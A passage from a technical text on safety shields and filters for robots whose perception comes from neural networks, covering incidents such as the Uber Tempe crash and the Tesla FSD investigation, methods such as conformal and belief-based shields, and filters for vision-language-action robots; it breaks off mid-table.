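The braking robot on its own never faces this conflict, because braking is safe everywhere in its safe set. A shield that always braked would need no perception, but it would keep the robot from going anywhere. The conflict appears once braking can also be dangerous. Suppose the corridor has a clean glass door across it. In one state, the door is shut 1.1 metres ahead and nothing is behind the robot, so it must brake. In the other, the door is open and a loaded cart is so close behind that the robot must keep going. If the camera cannot detect the glass, both states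 produce the same image.

One action has to be safe in all the states that look alike. With more than two such states, this is a stronger requirement than each pair sharing a safe action. If every observation has an action that meets this requirement, a shield can choose that action each time and keep the agent in the safe set, however poor the agent's perception.

The argument also applies if the two images differ but the network gives the same estimate for both. A better network could then solve the problem, whereas no network can tell two identical images apart.

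### Memory, extra sensors and lower speed

If the robot saw a reflection in the closed door two seconds ago, a shield with memory can treat the two states differently because their histories differ. The same proof applies to histories. If two states can follow the same sequence of observations and actions but share no safe action, even a shield with perfect memory cannot be safe in both. Memory can also go out of date, for example if someone shuts the door after the robot last saw it clearly.

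Scarbro and Mangal's simulations show how much memory can matter. In a grid world where 50 states produce only three different observations, a shield without memory reduced failures to 1–2% of runs, but only by leaving the agent stuck in 98–99%. Another shield updated a probability for every state after each observation. At its lowest-failure setting, about a third of runs finished safely, but 52% got stuck and 16% failed. In a balancing task where each observation almost identified the state, the shields with and without memory did equally well.

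A shield that accounts for every possible state can be too cautious. Scarbro and Mangal also tested a shield by Carr and others that tracks all the states consistent with the past and has to keep the agent safe in every one of them. In the taxiing task, the network confuses so many positions that this shield had no winning strategy and blocked almost every run from the first step. It gave a state with a probability of 0.01% the same weight as one with a probability of 49%.

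A second sensor can separate states that look identical to the first. An ultrasonic sensor detects glass, so its reading differs between the open and the shut door even though the image does not. How much this helps depends on whether the sensors fail together. If each misses an obstacle 1% of the time, independently of the other, both miss it once in 10,000 times. If the same conditions cause both to fail, both can miss it as often as once in 100 times. A person can also serve as the extra sensor, but people make mistakes too, as the remote assistant did in misjudging the school bus in Austin.

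Driving more slowly doesn't change the images, but it can make the safe action sets overlap. At 1 m/s, the robot may keep going if it has at least 0.35 metres, so at 1.1 metres from the glass door it can safely keep going whether the door is open or shut. If the cart slows down as well, the robot gains about three-quarters of a second to detect the glass or let the cart fall back.

Driving slower helps less against a constant error in distance, because the shield's limit shrinks with the speed. If the estimate is 0.3 metres too long, a shield with a limit of 0.35 metres lets the robot drive on when the box is actually 5 centimetres away. The robot then hits the box at its full speed of 1 m/s, only slightly below the faster robot's worst case of 1.1 m/s. To benefit from slower driving, the engineer has to keep the limit longer than the braking calculation requires.

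### How the estimate goes wrong

Delay has the same effect as a wrong distance. Suppose the network is perfect but takes 0.15 seconds to process an image. At 2 m/s the robot covers 0.3 metres in that time, so the estimate from an image taken at 1.3 metres reaches the shield when the robot is 1.0 metre away. The robot then collides at 0.9 m/s, as before, even though every estimate was correct when the camera took the picture.

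Changes in conditions, such as low sun through a window or steam from a kitchen, can spoil every image for minutes at a time, causing the long runs of errors that make a robot most dangerous. The network may also misclassify rare objects, such as a patient crawling on the floor, if it was trained on few or no examples of them. A test set with equally few examples will not reveal the problem.

Someone may also tamper with perception deliberately by altering the scene or the sensor signal. An error rate from ordinary data is a poor guide to this case, because an attacker chooses when and where to act and will look for inputs on which the network fails. A certificate of local robustness gives little protection against someone who can rearrange the scene.

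Whatever their cause, errors in the perception estimate affect the shield as well as the policy if both use that estimate. Suppose the network misses a box in one out of 1,000 encounters, and in another one out of 1,000 the network reports the box but the policy drives on. Without a shield, there would be about two collisions per 1,000 encounters. The shield prevents the collision caused by the policy but not the one caused by the network, which leaves about one per 1,000. An engineer who treated the shield as an independent safeguard and multiplied the two rates would expect one in a million.

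Hunt and colleagues' design slightly separates the policy from the shield, since the policy uses the whole image and only the shield depends on the detector. The policy might therefore brake for a box that the detector has missed. But both still use the same camera, and the policy may rely on its shield, as the Snake players did.

### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the software's outputs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then changed her classification several times between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people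 crossing away from a crosswalk.

The changing labels did so much harm because the software predicted an object's movement from its label and past positions, but discarded the past positions whenever the label changed. After each change, it treated Herzberg as a new object with no history. It had detected her in the road, but repeatedly predicted that she would stay still or move along her lane instead of crossing in front of the car. At roughly 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 29 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in less than a second and a half. A shield given her actual path would have had several seconds in which to act, but one that relied on the predicted path would have let the car continue.

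The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited a second before it began to slow the car. Uber had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. The Volvo's own emergency braking could have acted as a separate enforcer, but it was inactive while Uber's software was driving. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone.

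### San Francisco, 2023

The Uber car's enforcer acted too late, whereas a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco caused harm by promptly taking its fallback action, which was to pull over. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s).

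In the recall report it filed with NHTSA that November, Cruise said the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, so it commanded the car to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over makes sense after a side impact, but not with a person under the car. Exponent, an engineering firm whose analysis Cruise published in January 2024, found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software failed to distinguish the two situations even though they looked different on camera.

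Cruise's software had more than one fallback action, and choosing between them required an accurate estimate of what had just happened. The fallback therefore depended on perception, although designers often think of it as the part of the system that works when everything else has failed.

### Monitors for degraded perception

An engineer can add a monitor that checks whether perception is still reliable. The monitor might look for glare or blur in the image, compare two sensors, or test whether successive estimates are physically plausible. Fulton and Platzer's method for monitoring the environment includes a plausibility test, which Hunt and colleagues leave out. This test would catch a box that seems to jump a metre between images, but not the constant error in the braking example, where the estimates of 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1 metres fall by exactly the 0.2 metres that the model predicts.

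Monitors also make errors. Suppose perception is degraded in one minute out of 1,000, and the monitor detects 95% of those minutes but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the good ones. In 100,000 minutes it detects 95 of the 100 bad minutes and raises 999 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms are false. If the robot stops at each one, its owner will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which will make it miss more of the bad minutes. Uber's one-second delay was also a response to false alarms.

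An alarm also has to come while the robot can still stop. A system that hands control to a person needs an earlier alarm, because the person first has to notice it and understand the situation.

Timing is central to a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes using cameras while the driver supervises. Its monitor, called degradation detection, is supposed to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. The regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars in October 2024 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). On 18 March 2026 it opened an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars, with a second notice of the same title (2026). NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). The investigation will assess whether the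 monitor can detect degradation and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond" (NHTSA, 2026).

The findings so far suggest that Tesla's monitor often could not detect impaired cameras in time. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. According to the agency's account, quoted in the article, the system in the crashes it had reviewed either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes of this kind in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so both the monitor and the perception it was supposed to check had failed. Tesla later updated the monitor, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

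A safety check benefits most from a sensor that still works when the cameras do not, even if it is less accurate the rest of the time. Radar, for example, works in fog and glare. Tesla's cars once had it, but FSD stopped using it in 2021, and Elon Musk argued that the cameras had become so good that radar only added noise. That may be true of the average estimate in clear weather.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for more information in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the news site Electrek, lists some of the requests, including one about an internal Tesla document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". The investigation also covers a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If this second-hand account is right, the change may have made drivers less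 likely to notice the alert even when the monitor worked.

The investigation was still under way in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Nine crashes are not enough to calculate how often the monitor fails. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more. The agency would also need to know how often the monitor warned drivers in time and how often it warned them when nothing was wrong.

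## Shields that allow for perception error

A monitor can only react once perception has gone wrong, but a designer can also build an allowance for error into the shield. The shield then checks each action against all the states the agent might be in, instead of only the estimated one. The right method depends on what the designer knows about the errors, which could be the largest possible error, how often a set of estimates contains the true state, or how often the network gives each label in each state.

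### A margin of 0.3 metres

Suppose the braking robot's distance estimate is never wrong by more than 0.3 metres. At 2 m/s, the robot may keep going only if the box is at least 1.2 metres away. The shield therefore requires an estimate of at least 1.5 metres, which guarantees that the true distance is at least 1.2. The robot is then as safe as it would be with perfect perception.

The disadvantage is that the robot brakes too early. With an accurate estimate, it stops up to 0.5 metres from the box, and if the estimate is 0.3 metres too short, it stops up to 0.8 metres away. To get closer, the robot must first slow down, since the limit on the estimate falls to 0.65 metres at 1 m/s.

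A bound that always holds is hard to find. Suppose the largest error in 1,000 test images is 0.3 metres. Even if the robot works in exactly the same conditions, a new image has up to a 1 in 1,001 chance of a larger error. At ten images a second, that could happen about every 100 seconds. The margin also doesn't protect against a box that the network misses, because the shield then has no distance to compare.

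### Protective separation distance

Industrial safety engineers already use margins of this kind. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016 for robots that share a workspace with people, defines a protective separation distance. If a person comes closer than this, the robot has to slow down or stop. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates the specification's requirements. The distance is a sum of six terms:

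S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person can move before the robot has stopped |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it reacts |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while it brakes |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it |
| Z_d | Uncertainty in the person's measured position |
| Z_r | Uncertainty in the robot's own position |

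The specification covers robot arms, but the same sum applies to the braking robot. If nobody measures the person's speed, the specification uses 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 1.1 seconds to react and stop, so S_h is 1.76 metres. S_r is 0.2 metres and S_s is 1.0 metre. With a sensor uncertainty of 0.3 metres, and with C and Z_r set to zero, the distance is 3.26 metres.

Z_d has the same role as the 0.3-metre margin, but it is usually easier to justify in a factory because factories typically detect people with devices such as safety laser scanners, whose manufacturers specify a measurement tolerance. A neural network that finds people in camera images has no comparable figure.

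### Measurement-robust barrier functions

A safety filter based on a control barrier function h requires dh/dt ≥ −α(h), so that the agent approaches the edge of the safe set ever more slowly. If the filter calculates both sides from a wrong estimate, a command that seems to meet the condition may violate it in the true state. Dean and colleagues therefore strengthen the condition. In simplified notation, it becomes

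dh/dt − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h)

The filter calculates h and dh/dt at the estimated state. The largest possible error for the current image is ε, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command. L₁ bounds how much the condition's terms without the command can change per unit of error, and L₂ does the same for the command's effect. If every error stays within ε and the controller always satisfies this condition, the agent remains in the safe set. When ε is zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

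For the braking robot, h is d − v²/4. If only the distance d is uncertain and α(h) = kh, then L₁ is k and L₂ is zero. The condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −k(h − ε)

which is the ordinary condition with 0.3 metres subtracted from h. With k = 10, the robot may drive on at 2 m/s without braking if the estimate is at least 1.5 metres, the same limit as before.

L₂ matters when the error affects what a command will do. Braking at u raises h at a rate of vu/2, so a speed error of 0.1 m/s changes that rate by 0.05u, which grows as the robot brakes harder. If a system's position is so uncertain that a command could push it either way, a strong command may do more harm than a weak one.

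Dean and colleagues also calculate how much error the method can tolerate in each state. The tolerance is large if the agent would stay safe without any command, or if the command's effect is strong compared with how much it varies between nearby states. In their model of a learned estimator, part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of training images from nearby states, so halving that part takes four times as many images. An engineer can use the calculated tolerances to guide data collection, and should collect the most images where the tolerance is smallest.

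The method was tested on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled self-balancing vehicle, with limits on its tilt and on how fast the tilt changed. In one test, the measured tilt was always too low by 0.2 (presumably radians, or about 11 degrees). The vehicle left the safe set with an ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the robust one. In another test, a model trained on 800 images estimated position and tilt from a virtual camera, and again only the robust filter kept the vehicle in the safe set. The largest error in that filter's run was 0.201, slightly above the 0.2 it allowed for, so the theorem didn't strictly cover the run.

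The theory assumes that each image corresponds to exactly one state, so it does not cover a clean glass door that looks the same open and shut. It also requires a limit on the error at every point, but Dean and colleagues note that machine learning research usually studies average error.

### Margins that change from image to image

A fixed margin has to cover the worst image, so it is too large for most others. *GUARDIAN* calculates a new margin for each image, using the verification methods that prove local robustness. It assumes an attacker may have changed every pixel value by up to a stated amount. A verifier then bounds the estimates the network could produce for any image within that distance of the received image, including the unaltered one. The method widens these bounds by the network's largest error on unaltered images to get a box that contains the true state.

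A shield that allows for perception error overcomes a weakness of local robustness proofs, which show that an output is stable but not that it is correct. The verifier only has to bound the effect of an attack, and a separate error bound accounts for the network's ordinary mistakes. The engineer must still establish that error bound by calibration after training.

A filter based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability then allows the policy's command only if that command keeps the agent in the safe set from every state in the box, under any disturbance. Otherwise, the filter chooses the command with the best worst-case outcome.

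Even that command may not be safe for every state in the box. The agent still stays safe if, near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of control improves safety in every state the filter must account for. For example, steering right helps an aircraft near the left edge of a runway, whether it is 1 metre or 2 metres from the grass. The argument fails if the box is wide enough to reach both edges. The proof covers systems with a single control input, such as a rudder angle.

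The researchers tested the method on a taxiing aircraft moving at 5 m/s that had to stay within 10 metres of the centre line. Its network received 8-by-16-pixel images from a flight simulator. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.021, or about five of 255 steps if the values run from 0 to 1, steered the unprotected aircraft off the runway. With the filter, it stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.03 seconds of computation, well within the 0.1 seconds between decisions, though larger images and networks would take longer.

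Changes such as glare or an unfamiliar building alter an image by far more than a few steps per pixel. To handle them, *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) estimates how much each sensor reading differs from the training data and enlarges the margin accordingly. If the braking robot used a margin of 0.1 metres in its usual corridor and 0.6 metres in a steamy kitchen, its limit at 2 m/s would rise from 1.3 to 1.8 metres. The method needs no labelled data from the new conditions. In simulations, it kept a small racing car with a laser scanner and a four-legged robot with a camera safe when their sensor readings were unlike the training data.

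However, the margin grows only if the system detects that the reading is unfamiliar. If the uncertainty estimator assigns low uncertainty to a scene it has never encountered, the margin stays small even though the robot needs a large one. Yun and Azizan acknowledge in an earlier version, *ATOM-CBF* (2025), that safety depends on the estimator detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably. Their choice of estimator also affected how cautious the controller was and how well it performed its task.

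### From calibration data to a prediction set

Conformal prediction turns a network's single estimate of the state into a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. It does this without assuming a maximum error.

The engineer starts with calibration data, which are labelled images that the network did not train on. For each image, a common version of the method calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the true state, so a higher score means a worse prediction. If there are 99 calibration images and the engineer wants 95% coverage, the cut-off is the 95th-lowest score. In general, for n images and a coverage of 1 − α, the cut-off is the kth-lowest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.

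If the cut-off is 0.8, the prediction set for a new image contains every state that the network gives a probability of at least 0.2. For example, if the network gives "far" 0.70, "middle" 0.25 and "near" 0.05, the set contains "far" and "middle".

The method assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any place among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the cut-off, in which case the true state is in the set. This holds for a network of any design, even if its probabilities are inaccurate, but a poor network produces larger sets.

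However, the 95% is an average over all images. Suppose 90% of the calibration images show distant boxes and 10% show near ones. If the sets contain the true state in 99% of the distant images but only 60% of the near ones, overall coverage is still about 95%, even though the sets are unreliable for near boxes, where the robot most needs them.

### The conformal shield

Scarbro and colleagues use these sets to extend a shield that assumes perfect perception. The conformal shield permits an action only if the original shield permits it in every state in the set. If the braking robot's set contains distances of 1.1 and 1.3 metres, the robot must brake, because continuing is unsafe at 1.1 metres.

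They tested the shield on the taxiing task, with a small wheeled robot in a simulator standing in for the aircraft. They collected 5,500 camera images and divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states, one for each combination of five sideways positions and three headings. They used 60% of the images for training, 15% for calibration, 15% for testing and 10% for validation. For each true state, they counted how often each prediction set appeared in the test images. They then used a model checker to compute how likely a run was to fail or get stuck.

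Higher coverage led to fewer failures, but also to larger sets and more stuck states. With 95% coverage, the agent completed more runs than with a shield that assumed perfect perception. At 99% and 99.5%, it completed fewer because it often had no permitted action.

Scarbro and Mangal later tested the conformal shield in simulated runs of 20 steps with a learned controller. At 95% coverage, 75% of runs failed, none got stuck and 25% finished safely. At 99.5%, only 12.5% failed, but 85.5% got stuck and 2% finished safely. Failures fell mostly because runs got stuck and ended early. Of the 29 runs that did not get stuck at 99.5% coverage, 25 failed.

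Part of the problem is that coverage applies to each image, while a run contains many. If errors were independent and each set had 95% coverage, all 20 sets in a run would contain the true state only 36% of the time. With 99.5% coverage, they would do so 90% of the time.

### The shield changes its own data

A shield can undermine the coverage guarantee by changing which states the agent visits, because the agent's images then no longer match the calibration data. This is called control-based shift. In the example with near and distant boxes, a robot that spends half its time near boxes would have about 80% coverage instead of 95%.

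In the taxiing study, the researchers collected images by placing the robot at random positions on the taxiway. A robot that follows the centre line under a shield will probably visit those positions in very different proportions. Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded agent, collecting new calibration images from its runs, recalculating the sets and repeating. But new sets change the shield, which again changes the states the robot visits. Nobody has shown that this process converges.

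Scarbro and colleagues therefore leave two claims unproved. The first, about a single step, is that a permitted action leaves the agent in a state from which it could still stay safe enough, with a probability of at least the chosen coverage. Even this claim assumes perfect perception from the next step onwards. The second is that the probability of failure over a whole run stays below a limit, as it does with perfect perception. Their results on the taxiing task are evidence that the shield can help, but they don't prove either claim.

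### Tracking what the agent could be facing

A conformal shield treats each image separately. A belief-based shield also uses earlier observations and actions to work out which states are possible or likely.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) uses the shield that had no winning strategy in the taxiing task. The shield has to keep the agent safe in every possible state, however unlikely. The engineer has to know which labels each state can produce, but not how often, and the guarantee is strong as long as this list is complete.

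Carr and colleagues found that agents trained with such a shield could learn faster and perform better. The agents remained safe after the researchers turned the shield off, unlike the Snake-playing agents, which came to rely on theirs. The tasks differed, so a designer would need to test whether each new robot stays safe without its shield.

Scarbro and Mangal keep the probabilities but use a confidence interval for how often the network gives each label in each true state. If the network mislabels five of 100 images of a state, the 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. With 50 errors in 1,000 images, it narrows to between 3.7% and 6.5%.

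All the intervals must be correct at the same time. With 16 states and 16 labels, there are 256 of them, so a simple way to reach 95% confidence overall is to calculate each at about 99.98%. This makes the intervals wider and the shield more cautious.

### A belief between 0.4 and 0.6

Because the error rates are uncertain, the shield tracks a range of beliefs instead of a single one. Scarbro and Mangal illustrate the update with two states that do not change between observations. These could be the open and shut states of a glass door.

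The robot's belief that the door is open starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then outputs "open". It does so for 70% to 90% of images of an open door and for 20% to 40% of images of a shut one. The lowest possible new belief combines the lowest starting belief with the rates least favourable to "open":

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.538

The highest combines the opposite extremes:

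(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.871

The robot may drive on only if the probability that driving on is safe is at least a threshold β for every belief in the range. Driving on is safe only if the door is open, so the shield compares β with 0.538, the lowest probability of an open door in the range. It permits the action if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate a probability of 0.73 that the door is open and permit the action in both cases.

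If the network outputs "open" again, the lowest belief rises to 0.67 and the robot may drive on with β = 0.6. But this assumes the second label is new evidence. If the second image is almost the same as the first, the network will probably repeat its label, right or wrong. The intervals don't account for this, because they limit how often the network mislabels a shut door overall, not how often it does so right after a mistake.

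With more states, the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to track, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler set defined by a lowest and a highest probability for each state. This can only make the shield more cautious. They also tried a faster version that samples possible beliefs, but it can miss the worst ones, so it has no proof of safety.

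### The guarantee and four benchmarks

Suppose that whenever the perfect-perception shield permits an action in a safe state, the agent stays in the safe set at the next step with probability at least γ. Scarbro and Mangal prove that, if all the error rates lie within their intervals and the agent always has a permitted action, then

probability of staying safe for H steps ≥ (βγ)^H

If β and γ are both 0.99, this is about 0.55 after 30 steps, which take the braking robot three seconds. Guaranteeing 99% safety over the same period would require a β of about 0.9997 even if γ were 1, and few actions would meet that threshold when perception is noisy.

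The bound is often far below the results in simulation. In the Obstacle task, with β = 0.95 and 25 steps, it guarantees at least a 28% chance of avoiding failure. In simulation, about 94% of runs avoided failure, though most of those got stuck.

The experiments covered four tasks: staying on a taxiway (TaxiNet), crossing a grid with obstacles (Obstacle), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and crossing a grid with limited fuel (Refuel). Each entry below gives the percentages of runs that failed, that got stuck and that finished safely, at the setting with the fewest failures. The researchers ran each setting 200 times, with error rates drawn from the intervals.

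| Task | States, labels | Possible states only (Carr) | Single belief | Sampled beliefs | Interval shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 16, 16 | 9 / 91 / 0 | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 |
| Obstacle | 50, 3 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 |
| CartPole | 82, 82 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | Too slow |
| Refuel | 344, 29 | Too many sets | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0 / 100 / 0 | Too slow |

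The interval shield failed less often than the single-belief shield on both tasks where it could run. The evidence for TaxiNet is modest because the 95% confidence ranges for the two failure rates overlap (20–32% and 29–43%). A failure rate of about a quarter would be unacceptable for a real aircraft. Scarbro and Mangal attribute much of the failure rate to the network's labels, which often leave several positions plausible.

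When the researchers instead chose the setting with the most safe runs, simpler shields did better. On TaxiNet, the single-belief shield finished 63% of runs safely, while 36% failed and 1% got stuck. On Refuel, a shield with no memory and a β of only 0.5 finished 97% of runs safely, compared with 62% for the single-belief shield. Such a loose threshold leaves most decisions to the learned controller. Much of the safety may therefore come from the controller, which had been trained to avoid failure.

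### Stuck because of uncertainty

With perfect perception, an agent gets stuck when every action is too risky in its true state. Uncertain perception can leave it stuck even if every possible state has a safe action, because no single action is safe in all of them. Suppose the taxiing aircraft's set of possible states includes one near the left edge and one near the right. The shield requires a right turn in the first and a left turn in the second, so it permits neither.

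A shield without memory can also block every action because of states that the agent could not have reached. Suppose the braking robot has used its 1.5-metre limit all along and now gets an estimate of 1.2 metres at 2 m/s. With an error of up to 0.3 metres, the true distance could be 0.9 to 1.5 metres. No action is safe at 0.9 metres, so a shield that requires an action to be safe at every distance in that range would permit nothing. But the limit has kept the robot at least 1.0 metre away, so the true distance must be between 1.0 and 1.5 metres, and braking is safe.

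If an agent is stuck because its perception is uncertain, Scarbro and colleagues suggest that it could also take another reading, but this helps only if the new reading differs from the last one. A designer can instead let the shield take the best available action, as with perfect perception. Similarly, Dean and colleagues let their filter violate its condition at a high penalty so that it always returns a command. The guarantee is then no longer strict. *GUARDIAN* keeps its guarantee in this situation, but only when all the dangerous candidate states require the same direction of control.

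### Choosing a method

| Method | What it assumes about perception | What it guarantees | How conservative it is | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | A largest error that always holds | Safety in every run | Uses the full margin for every image | One comparison |
| Measurement-robust barrier function | A largest error for each image; one state per image | Safety in every run if some command always meets the condition | Grows with the error and with L₁ and L₂ | A small optimisation per decision |
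| *GUARDIAN* | Limits on the image change and on ordinary error | Safety in every run, for one control input and under its conditions near the edge | Adapts to each image | 0.03 s per step for a tiny image; grid grows exponentially |
| *ATOM-CBF* | An uncertainty estimate that detects unfamiliar inputs | Depends on that estimate | Larger margin for unfamiliar inputs | An uncertainty estimate and a filter step per decision |
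| Conformal shield | Calibration images like those the agent will receive | Average coverage; no proof for a run | Often stuck at high coverage | Low per image, but the number of possible sets grows exponentially |
| Possible states only | A complete list of the labels each state can produce | Safety in every run, if a winning strategy exists | Very high when labels are ambiguous | Microseconds per step, after a large calculation in advance |
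| Interval shield | Error rates within the intervals; each label is new evidence | At least (βγ)^H over H steps, with stated confidence in the data | High, but it can ignore unlikely states | 0.083 s per step with 16 states; too slow with 82 |

All of these methods also need a dynamics model. For the braking robot, a fixed margin is the natural choice if the network always detects the box, since stopping early does little harm. If the network sometimes misses the box, a larger margin won't help, and the engineer needs a method that allows for a blocked corridor being labelled "clear". Conformal and belief-based shields can do this. The interval shield would take most of the robot's 0.1 seconds between decisions even with only 16 states, so the single-belief version, which takes about 10 microseconds, is more practical. This version treats the measured error rates as exact, so the engineer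 would need many labelled images of blocked corridors.

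## Safety filters for robots driven by vision-language-action models

The shields described so far take a state estimate as input, such as the distance to a box. Many newer robots have no component that produces one. They run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the bowl", and outputs motor commands.

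Most of the experiments below use a VLA called π0.5. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), such a model receives one image from a camera facing the scene, another from a camera on the robot's wrist, and readings from the arm's own sensors. It outputs a chunk of several actions, each with six numbers for the movement and rotation of the hand and a command for the gripper.

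None of these outputs gives the position of a glass on the table. A safety filter can read the arm's position from its joint sensors, but it has to locate the surrounding objects itself and determine which are hazards. The braking robot could avoid everything, but an arm has to touch the cup it is supposed to pick up, so which objects are hazards depends on the instruction.

### AEGIS

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) present a filter called AEGIS in *VLSA* (this is Songqiao Hu, not the Hu of *LipNeXt*). It works with a finished VLA and needs no retraining. Before the arm moves, AEGIS locates a hazard in four steps:

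1. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in text, receives the instruction and a camera image. It names the one object most likely to obstruct the robot, for example "red milk carton".
2. An object detector searches the image for that name, and AEGIS keeps the match with the highest confidence.
3. Depth measurements from two viewpoints turn the matching pixels into points in space. AEGIS discards points outside the workspace, then the 20% farthest from the centre, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
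4. A program fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses these points.

A second ellipsoid, of fixed size, encloses the robot's hand. The barrier function h measures the gap between the two ellipsoids, and AEGIS makes the smallest change to the VLA's command that satisfies dh/dt ≥ −10h. With h in metres, a hand 4 cm from the carton may approach it at up to 0.4 m/s, and a hand 1 cm away at up to 0.1 m/s. At 20 decisions per second, the hand can close at most half the remaining gap before the next decision. The correction takes about 0.36 milliseconds, about 2% of the time the VLA needs.

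Hu and colleagues prove that the hand never touches the obstacle if the first three steps are accurate and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the hand. The proof covers the control calculation but assumes that perception is right, which is a strong assumption for a method that discards a fifth of the points. If the discarded points include the spout of a kettle, the ellipsoid may not enclose the spout, and the theorem doesn't rule out the hand hitting it.

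### SafeLIBERO

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They took 16 tasks from the LIBERO benchmark and added household objects as obstacles. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target and another with an obstacle in the arm's path. A full test runs each of the 32 versions for 50 episodes, or 1,600 in total.

| Hand movement | Policy | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
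|---|---|---|---|
| Movement and rotation | π0.5 alone | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Movement and rotation | π0.5 with AEGIS | 68.9% | 67.5% |
| Movement only | π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| Movement only | π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% |

Hu and colleagues report that obstacle avoidance improved by "over 50%", meaning percentage points. The share of episodes without a collision quadrupled, but with full hand movement, the robot still hit something in 31% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to misidentified or misplaced obstacles, ellipsoids that were too small, and the fact that AEGIS protects only the hand and not the rest of the arm.

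Avoiding collisions also helped the robot finish more tasks, partly because a toppled obstacle could hide the target. In the suite of long tasks, however, completion with full hand movement fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. After avoiding an obstacle, the arm could reach positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as high above the table, and the policy sometimes failed to recover.

The researchers also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm, on two tasks, each with two obstacle arrangements. They report that π0.5 hit the obstacles without the filter and avoided them with it. They show these results on video but give no collision rates, so the evidence for how often AEGIS works comes from simulation.

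### Reading the target from the policy's attention

The vision-language model is too slow to run at every decision, so this kind of filter analyses the scene once and can't follow a moving obstacle. In June 2026, Park and colleagues proposed KNOWS, a filter that gets part of its information from the VLA itself.

Each of a VLA's many attention heads calculates weights that determine how strongly the network draws on each part of the image. Park and colleagues recorded the weights of every head in π0.5 during four simulated episodes and found a few heads that concentrated on the object the robot was about to reach for. They used the best one in all their main tests.

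KNOWS tracks every movable object with a separate segmentation model, which outlines objects in the image. At each step, it scores each object by adding up the chosen head's recent attention to it and dividing by its area in the image, so that large objects don't score higher just because of their size. If one object scores clearly highest, KNOWS treats it as the target and everything else as an obstacle. Otherwise, it treats every object as an obstacle. A barrier-function filter then corrects the command, or stops the arm if no safe command exists.

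Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds because the VLA has already computed nearly everything required. The whole filter takes 49.3 milliseconds per step, mostly for segmentation, depth processing, target selection and correction. This barely fits into the 50 milliseconds between decisions, even with the VLA running on a separate high-end graphics processor.

Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and compared KNOWS with a stand-in for AEGIS, which received the obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it. Averaging their results over the four suites of tasks gives these figures:

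| Obstacles | Measure | No filter | Fixed obstacle | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Episodes with a collision | 82.3% | 20.8% | 27.4% |
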